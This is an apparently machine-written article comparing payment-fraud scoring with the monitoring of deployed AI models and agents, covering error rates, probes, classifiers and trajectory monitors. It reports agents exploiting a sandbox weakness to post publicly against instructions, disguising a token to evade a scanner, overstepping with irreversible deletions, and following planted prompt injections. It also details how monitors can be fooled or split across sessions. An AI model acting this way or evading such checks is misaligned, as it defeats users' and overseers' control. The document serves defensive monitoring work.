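# Scoring the outputs of deployed AI for risk: lessons from payment fraud monitoring

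## How card payments are scored for fraud and what corresponds in AI

Card fraud is the use of a payment card or its details to take money without the cardholder's consent. Banks, card networks and payment processors look for it with software that gives each payment a risk score, which ranks payments by how likely they are to be fraudulent. The system acts when the score is high enough. Companies that offer AI models now run similar software on what their models write and do. This monitoring is separate from the model's training and takes place on the live product. As in fraud detection, the basic difficulty is that nearly everything being checked is harmless.

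Payment firms have done this for much longer, and regulators publish figures on the results, so this section begins with card payments.

### One payment, from request to dispute

Suppose someone types a card number into a shop's website to buy headphones for €80. The shop's payment processor sends an authorisation request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave out the card. The issuer must approve or decline the payment while the buyer waits.

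In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe what happens next as five layers of control, modelled on the system their industrial partner used every day. The first four layers are automatic, and only the fifth involves people.

The first, simple checks are whether the card is active, whether the balance and spending limit cover the purchase, and whether someone has made too many attempts. For an online purchase, a server has a few milliseconds to reply, and a payment that fails goes no further. Payments that pass then go through blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. The real rules are secret, but a made-up example in the paper refuses any internet payment to an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the information in the payment request, not the cardholder's history. They have to be very precise, because every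 mistake is a false decline, an honest payment refused on suspicion of fraud.

The headphones order passes, the bank authorises the payment, and the buyer sees a confirmation page. The software then adds context about the cardholder: average spending, the number of purchases that day, and the locations of the last few. An €80 order from an electronics shop is weak evidence of fraud by itself, but stronger evidence on a card usually used for €15 lunches. A further set of hand-written rules turns this context into scores. In the paper's example, a payment scores 0.95 if it comes less than an hour after a payment on another continent. A statistical model, trained on past payments whose outcome the company has learned, also estimates the probability of fraud. It can detect combinations of features that no investigator has thought of. Nobody can correct it by hand, so the company retrains it,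 usually at the end of each day.

Only the highest-scoring payments reach an investigator, who calls the cardholder. If the cardholder did not make the payment, the investigator immediately blocks the card and checks its other recent payments. Investigators can make only a few of these checks a day, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators may ignore further alerts when too many prove false.

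If nobody calls, the bank learns of the fraud only if the cardholder notices an €80 payment on a statement and disputes it. The bank can then reverse the payment (a chargeback). The delay depends on how often cardholders read their statements, and paperwork adds to it. Payments that nobody disputes count as genuine after a set period, such as a month, so unnoticed frauds enter the training data as genuine purchases.

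In this design, the score arrives after the issuing bank has approved the payment, so it is too late to prevent the €80 loss but can still be used to block the thief's next purchase. A firm that wants to use the score to decide on the payment itself has to compute it before the bank responds. Classification may then have to take no more than tens of milliseconds, according to *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook.

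### How rare fraud is

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives official European fraud rates for cards in 2024. Of about 111 billion card payments, some 17 million were fraudulent, which is 0.015%, or one in 6,500. The rate by value was higher, at 0.033%, because the average fraudulent payment (€76) was about twice the size of the average payment.

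The headphones purchase is a remote card payment, a riskier group than payments in person. About one in 1,500 remote payments (0.068%), which are mostly online, was fraudulent, compared with about one in 33,000 payments in person (0.003%). Remote payments made up 18% of all card payments by number and around 83% of the fraudulent ones.

Other countries' figures are higher by value. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives a fraud-to-turnover ratio of 0.057 for 2025, evidently a percentage, or 5.7p in every £100 spent. The law firm Orrick (2026), citing Federal Reserve data, reported 17.6 cents in every $100 for American debit and prepaid cards in 2023. Differences in what each body counts may explain some of the gap. Averages also conceal wide variation. Digital Transactions reported that 1.12% of transactions on American prepaid cards were fraudulent, more than seventy times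 the European average for all cards.

These are mostly rates of successful fraud, but a monitor also receives attempts that fail. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money. In 2025 card fraud cost £594.9 million, and the industry stopped another £1.33 billion, so criminals tried to take more than three times what they got. Anyone who uses a published fraud rate to plan a monitor should expect a higher rate in incoming traffic.

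### Why firms accept some of it

Patrick McKenzie, who worked for several years at the payments company Stripe, writes in *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes* that the industry understands perfectly well that "the optimal amount of fraud is not zero". McKenzie mentions this in passing without arguing for it, but the argument is simple. A bank could end card fraud by refusing every payment. Short of that, each further reduction in fraud means refusing payments that look more like honest ones. The Fraud Detection Handbook says it is close to impossible to tell fraudulent payments from honest ones using only the raw details of a transaction, which is why firms add so much context. Even with that context, some fraudulent and honest payments look alike, and past a certain point a firm loses more from the honest business it turns away than it saves by preventing fraud.

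The losses are also bearable. The average British card fraud cost £158 in 2025, down from £410 ten years earlier, and UK Finance notes that banks refund customers in almost all cases.

Whether an amount of fraud is optimal depends on who bears the losses. American merchants bore 49.9% of debit card fraud losses in 2023 and banks 28.3%, according to Digital Transactions. In Europe, payment users bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, and the EBA and ECB found that the share ranged from 12% to more than 87% across countries. An issuer that sets its own tolerance for fraud is therefore accepting losses that fall partly on merchants and payment users.

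The argument for tolerating some failures applies to AI when the harm is small and someone can repair or compensate for it. The argument is much weaker when an AI deletes a production database, and it fails when an AI helps someone with a weapon, because the people harmed never had an account with the company and no refund would reach them.

### The measures of error

Take a million remote card payments at the European rate, of which 680 are fraudulent, and give the monitor a made-up but plausible performance.

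| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 510 | 170 | 680 |
| Honest | 2,000 | 997,320 | 999,320 |
| Total | 2,510 | 997,490 | 1,000,000 |

The threshold is the score above which the system acts, and a payment whose score has passed it is a flag. Four ratios describe the result:

- The base rate is the share of all payments that are really fraudulent: 680 in a million, or 0.068%.
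- Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the monitor flags: 510 of 680, or 75%. The other 170 are misses.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest payments that it flags: 2,000 of 999,320, or 0.2%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are really fraudulent: 510 of 2,510, or 20%.

So a monitor that is wrong about only one honest payment in 500 still produces four false alarms for every fraud it finds. Plain accuracy is useless here because this monitor makes 2,170 mistakes, while a program that never flagged anything would make only 680, by missing every fraud. The Fraud Detection Handbook rejects the simple error count for card fraud for this reason.

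The ratios are connected:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the same monitor were moved from remote payments to all European card payments, where the base rate is 0.015%, its precision would fall from 20% to about 5%, even though its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. A claim about a monitor's precision therefore means little without the base rate. McKenzie illustrates this with a high base rate, using a pond in which half the fish are blue. Someone who catches nine fish there will seem to be good at catching blue fish, mostly because the pond has so many of them.

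Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers, and raising it does the reverse. The score is a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 95% of the payments with a score of 0.95 turn out to be fraudulent. An investigator chose the 0.95 in the two-continents rule without calibrating it.

### An exchange and an action under a monitor

The simplest AI case is a chatbot. The user's prompt and the model's response together make an exchange. A monitor, which may be a smaller model trained for the job, reads the exchange and returns a score. If the score is below the threshold, the user gets the answer and notices nothing. If it is above, the company can withhold the answer, hand the request to a less capable model (a fallback), or deliver the answer and queue the exchange for a human reviewer. This is roughly the path of a card payment,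 with the AI company in the issuer's place. One difference is that a fraud investigator can call the cardholder, who is not the suspect and knows whether the payment was genuine. When an AI company suspects that a user means harm, it has only the suspect to contact.

When the AI is an agent, its user corresponds to the cardholder. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, running commands and changing files as it goes, and the whole sequence of steps is its trajectory. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail a monitor for one such agent, the company's programming tool Claude Code. By default, the tool asks the user to approve each command or file change. Users approve 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they stop paying close attention, much as fraud investigators do when too many alerts are false. In auto mode, a monitor decides whether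 to approve each action instead of the user.

One of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its internal incident log, begins with a user asking the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side versions of a program. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches some of them, and issues a command to delete those. Before the command runs, the system checks it against fixed rules. Reading and searching files are on a list of safe actions and skip the monitor. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review and reverse them later. Deleting branches on a shared server fits neither exemption, so the command goes to the monitor.

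The monitor is another language model, at the time of writing Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the monitor. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. It checks the command again, this time reasoning at length, only if the first check flags it. This arrangement is called a cascade. Here the monitor blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

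Anthropic tested the whole system on 10,000 real commands from its own employees' sessions and found a false positive rate of 0.4%. The system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out.

Anthropic gives no base rate, so readers can't calculate the precision. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, the formula above would put precision at about 17%. At one in 10,000, it would be about 2%, or some fifty refusals for each dangerous command stopped. That would be intolerable if every refusal meant a phone call, but here the agent usually only has to make one more attempt after a mistaken refusal, which is an advantage over payments.

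### Four kinds of AI failure

Card fraud monitoring looks for one thing, payments the cardholder did not agree to. AI monitoring has to look for at least four different things, which leave different kinds of evidence.

User misuse occurs when someone asks for harmful help and the model gives it. The evidence is in the exchange itself, but the user's intent is hard to judge, since a student and a poisoner can ask about a toxin in the same words.

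The deleted branch is an example of an action beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic describes two ways this can happen. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a private test copy. Neither case involves hostile reasoning that a monitor could detect, so the monitor has to compare the action with what the user permitted. This is the closest AI equivalent of an unauthorised card payment, but the permission is far less specific. The EBA and ECB explain that European rules for remote payments tie the cardholder's authentication code to a particular amount and payee, whereas a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't specified which files to change or how. In most of the misses that Anthropic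 examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to it.

Outsiders can also cause unauthorised actions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, and the agent reads and follows them. This closely resembles what UK Finance calls authorised fraud, where a criminal tricks account holders into sending the money themselves. The credentials are genuine in both cases. UK Finance observes that victims of investment scams tend to ignore warnings because they believe in the person they are paying. Anthropic's design addresses the equivalent problem by keeping the planted text away from the monitor, so that the text cannot deceive the monitor as well as the agent.

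Fraud monitoring offers little guidance on models that pursue their own ends, because a payment card has no aims. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this behavior in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model it releases for it. Such a model might take steps that each look harmless, in which case its written reasoning may be the only evidence of its aims. It might also hide its reasoning and be caught by its actions. Anthropic therefore regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary.

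A chatbot can also confidently give a wrong answer, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. Nobody intends harm, and the exchange may look normal. A fraud score depends largely on comparing a payment with the cardholder's habits, but a similar comparison can miss a false statement, because the statement may be typical of the model that wrote it. To catch the error, a monitor needs some way to check the facts, or at least a sign that the model was uncertain.

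A monitor built for one of these failures may do badly on another. Anthropic tuned its monitor to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had examples of those, and the 83% figure applies only to the overeager actions. A single recall figure for "harmful outputs" averages over problems with different evidence and probably very different base rates.

### Which parts correspond

The pairings in the table are inferences from descriptions by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues and by Anthropic, neither of whom compares the two fields. Some pairs match less closely than they appear to. For example, a bank's fixed rules reject plainly bad payments before any scoring, while Claude Code's fixed rules let plainly harmless actions through.

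The most serious gap is that AI has no close counterpart to the chargeback. Cardholders receive a list of their payments and have a financial reason to report the fraudulent ones. Someone who acted on a wrong AI answer may never find out it was wrong, and a user who got the harmful help they wanted will not report it. A month without a complaint is therefore fair evidence that a payment was honest, but hardly any evidence that an AI output was harmless.

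| Card payments | AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Request for authorisation | An exchange, or a single action by an agent |
| Security checks and blocking rules | List of safe actions that skip the monitor |
| Cardholder's spending history | User's messages and the agent's earlier commands |
| Fraud score and threshold | Monitor's score and threshold, or a yes-or-no verdict |
| Consent to a stated amount and payee | User's instructions, often vague |
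| Declined payment, blocked card | Withheld answer, fallback, refused action, stopped agent |
| Investigator's call to the cardholder | Question to the user, for agent actions only |
| Known sum of money at stake in each event | |
| Chargeback | |
| Undisputed payments counted as genuine after a set period | |
| | Model's written reasoning |

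## Choosing what to score and which signals to use

The details of a card payment rarely reveal fraud on their own, so firms add what they know about the card and the merchant. AI companies similarly have to choose how much a monitor reads, from a single command to everything an account has done in a month.

### Scoring a payment against its history

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* shows how to turn past payments into features, the numbers a fraud model takes as input. It uses 1.8 million simulated payments. For each customer, the software calculates the number of payments and their average amount over the past one, seven and thirty days. For each terminal, the point of sale that took the payment, it calculates the number of payments and the share that were fraudulent, over windows of the same lengths. Two more features mark payments made at night and on weekends.

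One of the simulated payments is for 73.85, late on a Sunday evening. That is about three times this customer's average of 23.63 over the past thirty days, though it would be ordinary for another customer in the data, who averages about 62 per payment. The frequency features add little here. They show two payments in 24 hours on a card that its owner normally uses three or four times a day. A burst of ten would have suggested that a thief was spending quickly.

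Now suppose that 11 of the terminal's 21 payments in a thirty-day window were fraudulent, as they were for one terminal in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system*. This is the strongest evidence of all, because fewer than 1% of all payments in the simulation are frauds. An investigator would now have good reason to call the customer, although the payment alone gave none. The payment of 73.85 was one of the simulated frauds.

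Different features help detect different frauds. In another simulated fraud, someone paid 17.39 with a card that averages 15.85, at the card's usual rate of about three payments a day. The payment looked normal for that card, so only the terminal's record could reveal the fraud. A terminal's record can also be misleading, since the customer who paid at the terminal with 11 frauds was honest. The fraud there may have ended, as none of the five payments in the more recent seven-day window was fraudulent.

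The terminal windows all end a week before the payment being scored because firms do not learn of frauds immediately. A terminal that criminals took over on Monday therefore still has a clean record on Friday.

Adding recent payment history improved fraud detection in a study of real transactions. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) used Belgian card payments from March to May 2015 and trained the same kind of model on progressively more inputs. It measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. On online payments, where guessing would score about 0.004, the model scored 0.212 with the raw payment details, 0.343 with the card's activity over the previous 24 hours added, and 0.383 with the terminal's activity added as well.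 For in-person payments, the scores were 0.082, 0.144 and 0.167. The history features were only counts and amounts, without any record of past fraud.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, found the same effect when a language model does the scoring. They gave several models payments from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, first alone and then with the customer's recent payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 21.6 percentage points below a conventional fraud model's without the history and 5.0 points above it with the history. Sonnet also blocked almost three times as many payments, which by itself raises recall. GPT-5.4's result is better evidence because its recall rose by 6.8 points while it blocked fewer payments. However, more than a third of the payments in this test came from customers with no earlier payments to use as history.

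Payment companies now use much longer histories. According to *TREASURE* (2025), a model that Visa is preparing for deployment reads up to 512 past payments, more than two years' worth for most cardholders. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), Han, Jiang and colleagues describe a model at the payments company Ant International that reads separate histories for the user, the card and the device, and also uses links between users. They point out that a user's history can look ordinary while the device has a bad record.

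In the summer of 2026, Ant ran this model and two older ones on live payments without letting them act, a practice called shadow deployment. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest contained 29.79% of those that later proved risky, compared with 7.39% for a conventional decision-tree model. The new model also has a different design and about seven billion parameters, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra histories alone.

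### The units an AI monitor can score

Each payment request requires one decision, so payment firms have an obvious unit to score. An AI company has to choose among several units, and the table lists the main ones.

| Unit | What a monitor can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Harmful text as the model writes it | Meaning that depends on later words |
| Output | An openly harmful answer | Meaning that depends on the question |
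| Exchange | A harmless-looking answer to a harmful question | A purpose spread over several exchanges |
| Tool call | A destructive command, before it runs | Harm that builds up over acceptable commands |
| Trajectory | A series of steps towards a forbidden result | Work spread over several sessions |
| Account | Repeated attempts, or a sudden change in use | Work spread over several accounts |

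A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Scoring every token lets the company stop an answer partway, but the monitor has to use very little compute. The usual choice is a probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers that model computes while producing each token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful chunks of agents' work, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless trajectories.

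A single token is weak evidence of harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their probe on scores averaged over neighbouring tokens, to prevent a harmless answer from being flagged because of one stray high score.

A monitor that works well on one unit may do badly on another. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG, an existing guard model for agents, judged whole trajectories better than the general model it was fine-tuned from, but judged single steps worse.

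### From outputs to exchanges

An answer such as "yes, that amount is enough" may be harmless or dangerous, depending on the question. Anthropic's earlier defence against weapons-related misuse used one classifier to score the prompt and another to score the answer, so neither had both as input. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

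Anthropic tested both systems by red-teaming, with participants trying to get past the defences and obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure if it got harmful detail on more than five of the eight. The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries (one per 53,000), and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 (one per 113,000), so the rate fell by about half.

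These counts are very small. If the two systems were equally strong and failures fell at random among the queries, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. More importantly, the exchange classifier used a larger model to judge answers than the old system did, and cost about 50% more to run, so some of the improvement may come from the model's size.

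Other results also favor scoring exchanges. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. A later two-stage version had 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the first exchange classifier. The best argument for scoring exchanges, which doesn't depend on these counts, is that a monitor given the question and answer together has all the information that two separate monitors have, and can also use the relationship between the two.

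### From single actions to trajectories

Most guards for agents in live products judge one tool call at a time, according to *AgentTrust* (2026). Designers must still decide what counts as one call. In Claude Code, Anthropic treats a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor judges what the script does, because the command that starts it may look harmless.

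OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company found checks on single actions insufficient. It describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which OpenAI had given to a limited number of its own staff. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub.

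In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then disguised the token so the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to a result nobody would approve.

OpenAI withdrew the model, trained it further, and built a monitor that reads the entire trajectory as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

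The published evidence that this works is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and reports catching "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but it gives neither a recall figure nor a false positive rate. It rated all the misses as low severity. One was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out, so the low rating describes the outcome better than the risk.

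A monitor that waits for the whole trajectory also gives its verdict too late to prevent harm, as *PASTABench* (2026) points out. Judging each action before it runs, with the earlier steps in view, avoids this problem. *AgentDoG2* (2026) describes a guard that does this by reading the history and the proposed action, but not the action's result.

### What the monitor reads and how often it runs

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares these designs directly. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated transcripts of agents at work. In some of the harmful transcripts, a user splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests. In others, the agent obeys instructions that an outsider planted in a web page or email.

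They also checked whether the monitor flagged harmful transcripts at the right time. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window that began when the agent first committed to something harmful and ended when it carried out the attacker's goal. A flag counted as timely only if it came within this window. The table shows four of the designs, which all use the same language model for monitoring and flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

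| Monitor reads | Monitor judges | Runs | Divided tasks: recall | Divided tasks: timely | Planted instructions: recall | Planted instructions: timely |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's current message | Agent's action | Once per agent message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Conversation so far | Purpose of the tasks together | Once per message | 96% | 17% | Over the limit | Over the limit |
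| Conversation so far | Agent's current action | Once per agent message | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations that a first model picks from the conversation | The quotations | Twice per agent message | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Conversation history helped, as history does with payments. Recall on divided tasks rose from 78% to 94% when a monitor that judged the agent's action could also read what came before it. The question put to the monitor mattered just as much. When it judged the agent's action, it caught nearly all the agents that obeyed planted instructions. When it judged the purpose of the tasks instead, it could not separate those agents from ones that ignored the instructions, and no threshold kept false alarms below 63%. The planted text is in the conversation either way, so only the agent's actions differ.

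Most of the untimely flags were early. An early flag may not be a failure, because stopping a harmful task early still prevents the harm, and the 10% limit already accounts for the effect on honest users. But Pramod and colleagues inspected some of the early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A monitor that flags such steps may be reacting to things that honest users also do.

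With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent immediately refused a harmful request. These flags may be useful to a company looking for users with bad intentions, but they are false positives for one trying to stop harmful actions, because the agent took none.

All these figures are probably higher than they would be in live use. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and Pramod and colleagues chose some thresholds using the same transcripts they reported results on. A false positive rate of 10% would also be unacceptable in most products.

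### The account as a unit

Some misuse is not visible in any single trajectory. *Magnet* (2026) finds that monitoring each session separately fails when a user builds up a harmful capability over many sessions that each look harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who also splits the work across accounts, which a standard monitor cannot connect because it reads one conversation at a time. In a report quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

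The comparison with card fraud is closest when someone steals an account, because in both cases the owner's past use shows what is normal and a sudden change is evidence of theft. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use an AI model, and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

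Comparing an account's behaviour with its own past fails when someone opens the account to misuse it, because it has no history of honest use. Its history can still show a pattern of harmful requests, but the monitor has to compare those requests with a rule or with other users' behaviour. If the attacker keeps opening new accounts, the provider also needs ways to link them, much as Ant's payment model uses links between users.

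### Evidence to withhold from the monitor

Adding history usually improves a fraud score, but giving an AI monitor all the available text could mislead it, because some of that text comes from the agent under suspicion and some may come from an attacker. The agent can write a persuasive case for a dangerous command, which a thief can't do for a fraudulent payment because a payment request has no field for such an argument.

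This is why the Claude Code monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and its descriptions of what each command is for. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, which can contain planted instructions.

The monitor did worse on the test set of overeager actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the record it read. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the verdict. When the monitor saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly requested because it could not see the requests. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and its test set is small, so the differences may be uncertain.

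Anthropic withholds tool results from the monitor and accepts that this makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found it by looking up the user's jobs, or it may have made it up. The monitor can't distinguish these cases without the result of the lookup.

The design also depends on knowing who wrote each instruction. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the first agent becomes the second one's "user". Every instruction it gives then looks like an order from the user, even if the real user never wanted the work done. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back.

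OpenAI, by contrast, uses a monitor that reads its own coding agents' internal reasoning as well as their tool use, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The case of the disguised access token shows the advantage. The model had written openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get past the scanner. A monitor that read only commands would have had to infer this.

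Claude Code's monitor decides whether an action may go ahead, so an agent that persuades it to approve a harmful action can do immediate damage. The OpenAI system that Tarre describes reviews sessions after they end. An admission of wrongdoing in the agent's reasoning is useful to that review. A persuasive excuse can still mislead the review, but it can no longer get a command approved.

A monitor can also use one model to pick out quotations and a second to judge them. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, this design had the highest share of timely flags on divided tasks. It requires two model calls for each agent message, and the second model doesn't see anything the first leaves out.

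### Signals of a wrong answer

These methods look for a harmful purpose or a forbidden action. Catching a wrong dose of a medicine takes different evidence.

Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, compares several kinds of evidence on 1,350 answers that three open models wrote from supplied documents. People had marked the passages that the documents did not support. Kaman scores links between words, because an answer can describe a real event and attach it to the wrong person. About 7% of the links were wrong. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong link gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

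Disagreement between repeated samples is one sign of error. The monitor has the model answer the same question ten more times, and a second model checks whether the new answers contradict the first. This should work because a model that has invented a dose will often invent a different one next time. The method reached an AUROC of 0.725, but it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

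An external verifier compares the answer with evidence from outside the model. In Kaman's test, a second model checked each sentence against the supplied document and reached 0.767. It was strong on questions about a short passage but less reliable when the source was a structured record, such as a table of facts about a business. A verifier also can't detect errors in its source. If a leaflet prints the wrong dose, an answer that copies it will pass.

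The probability the model assigned to its own words was a much weaker signal, at 0.610. Kaman combined all three and reached 0.793, though a plain average of the three risk scores did almost as well, at 0.787. A reviewer who used the combined score to check the riskiest 20% of links would find 60% of the wrong ones, compared with 50% using disagreement alone. The models in this test were small and date from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

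A probe takes less computation because it reads activations the model has already produced and needs neither extra answers nor a source document. Kaman lists probes among the established methods but does not test one. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built detected cyber misuse with 93.1% recall, but that does not establish that a probe would detect false statements equally well. If a model learned the wrong dose from its training data, its activations may contain no sign of doubt for a probe to detect.

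## Scoring every output within the time and cost allowed

A monitor that reads more evidence takes longer and costs more to run, and nearly all the events it checks are harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model to check every interaction could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. Payment firms have a similar problem and must also meet deadlines that other companies set.

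### The time a payment allows

A card payment has to be approved or declined within a few seconds. Some businesses that issue cards through Stripe decide for themselves whether to approve each purchase, and Stripe gives them two seconds to reply (*Issuing real-time authorizations*). Increase, another payments company, allows four seconds to look up the payment, decide, and send the answer (*Real-time decisions*).

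The fraud score gets only a small part of this time. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that in about 2023 Radar, the company's fraud monitor, assessed more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in less than 100 milliseconds. Mastercard (2024) gives less than 50 milliseconds for a newer part of its own scoring. Axios' *Minute by minute*, which Visa sponsored, gives 20 milliseconds for a score meant to catch criminals who guess card numbers. These are the companies' own figures and may cover different parts of the work, but all are far below the outer limit. The rest of the time presumably goes to carrying messages between the shop, the network and the bank, and to the bank's other checks.

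The systems also have to keep up at busy times. Visa (2024) gives a rate of 65,000 payments a second for a system that uses more than 500 attributes and two years of account history. This is evidently peak capacity, because the 160 billion payments a year that Visa cites average only about 5,000 a second.

### Work done before the payment arrives

Firms meet these deadlines by doing much of the arithmetic in advance. Stripe's *Shepherd* gives the example of a feature that counts the charges a business has processed over the last seven days. The simplest method stores every charge and counts them when the next payment arrives. If a shop had 70,000 charges a week, the software would have to fetch that many records while the buyer waits. Stripe instead keeps running subtotals, which it calls tiles, and adds them up. If each tile covered an hour (an invented length), the software would fetch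 168 numbers.

Doing more of the work in advance makes the payment faster, but the totals may be out of date. This matters when a thief makes twenty payments in two minutes, because a total updated overnight will not include any of them. Stripe therefore updates some features continuously, and 99% of those updates take effect within 150 milliseconds. It keeps these features in a fast, expensive data store, and puts features that change slowly in a cheaper one that it refills in bulk.

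Stripe also reproduces the delays when it trains a model. If a total will be several hours old in live use, the training data contains the total as it stood several hours before each payment. Otherwise the model would learn to rely on information it will not have when it scores live payments.

When the payment arrives, the software only has to fetch the totals, add the details of the purchase, and run the model. An AI monitor can't prepare in quite the same way, because much of what it reads is new text. But the monitored model has already processed that text to answer the user, and the monitor can reuse the results. This saves work when scoring, roughly as the tiles do for Stripe, though none of these companies draws the comparison.

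### How a probe scores each token

Each layer of a language model produces its own activations for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ stands for the activations at token t, and w and b are the weights and constant learned in training. The total zₜ is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, −4 gives 0.02, and +6 gives 0.998.

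To smooth out stray high scores, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has +6, the average is about −3.4 and the score is 0.03. In live use they replace this with a moving average, which the software can update from a single stored number:

new average = α × current logit + (1 − α) × previous average

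The constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value smooths more heavily.

Training is also difficult because Anthropic labels whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then one turns to nerve agents while the other stays harmless. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit, so that the highest-scoring tokens count most. A low score on the opening paragraph then adds almost nothing to the training loss, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. This matches live use, where one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

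They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read activations from every layer. The probe did better than a separate small language model trained for the same job, and almost as well as one about three times larger. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did, which is a serious drawback in a product that scientists use.

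A probe takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which by their count has 46 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### The cost of running a probe on a live service

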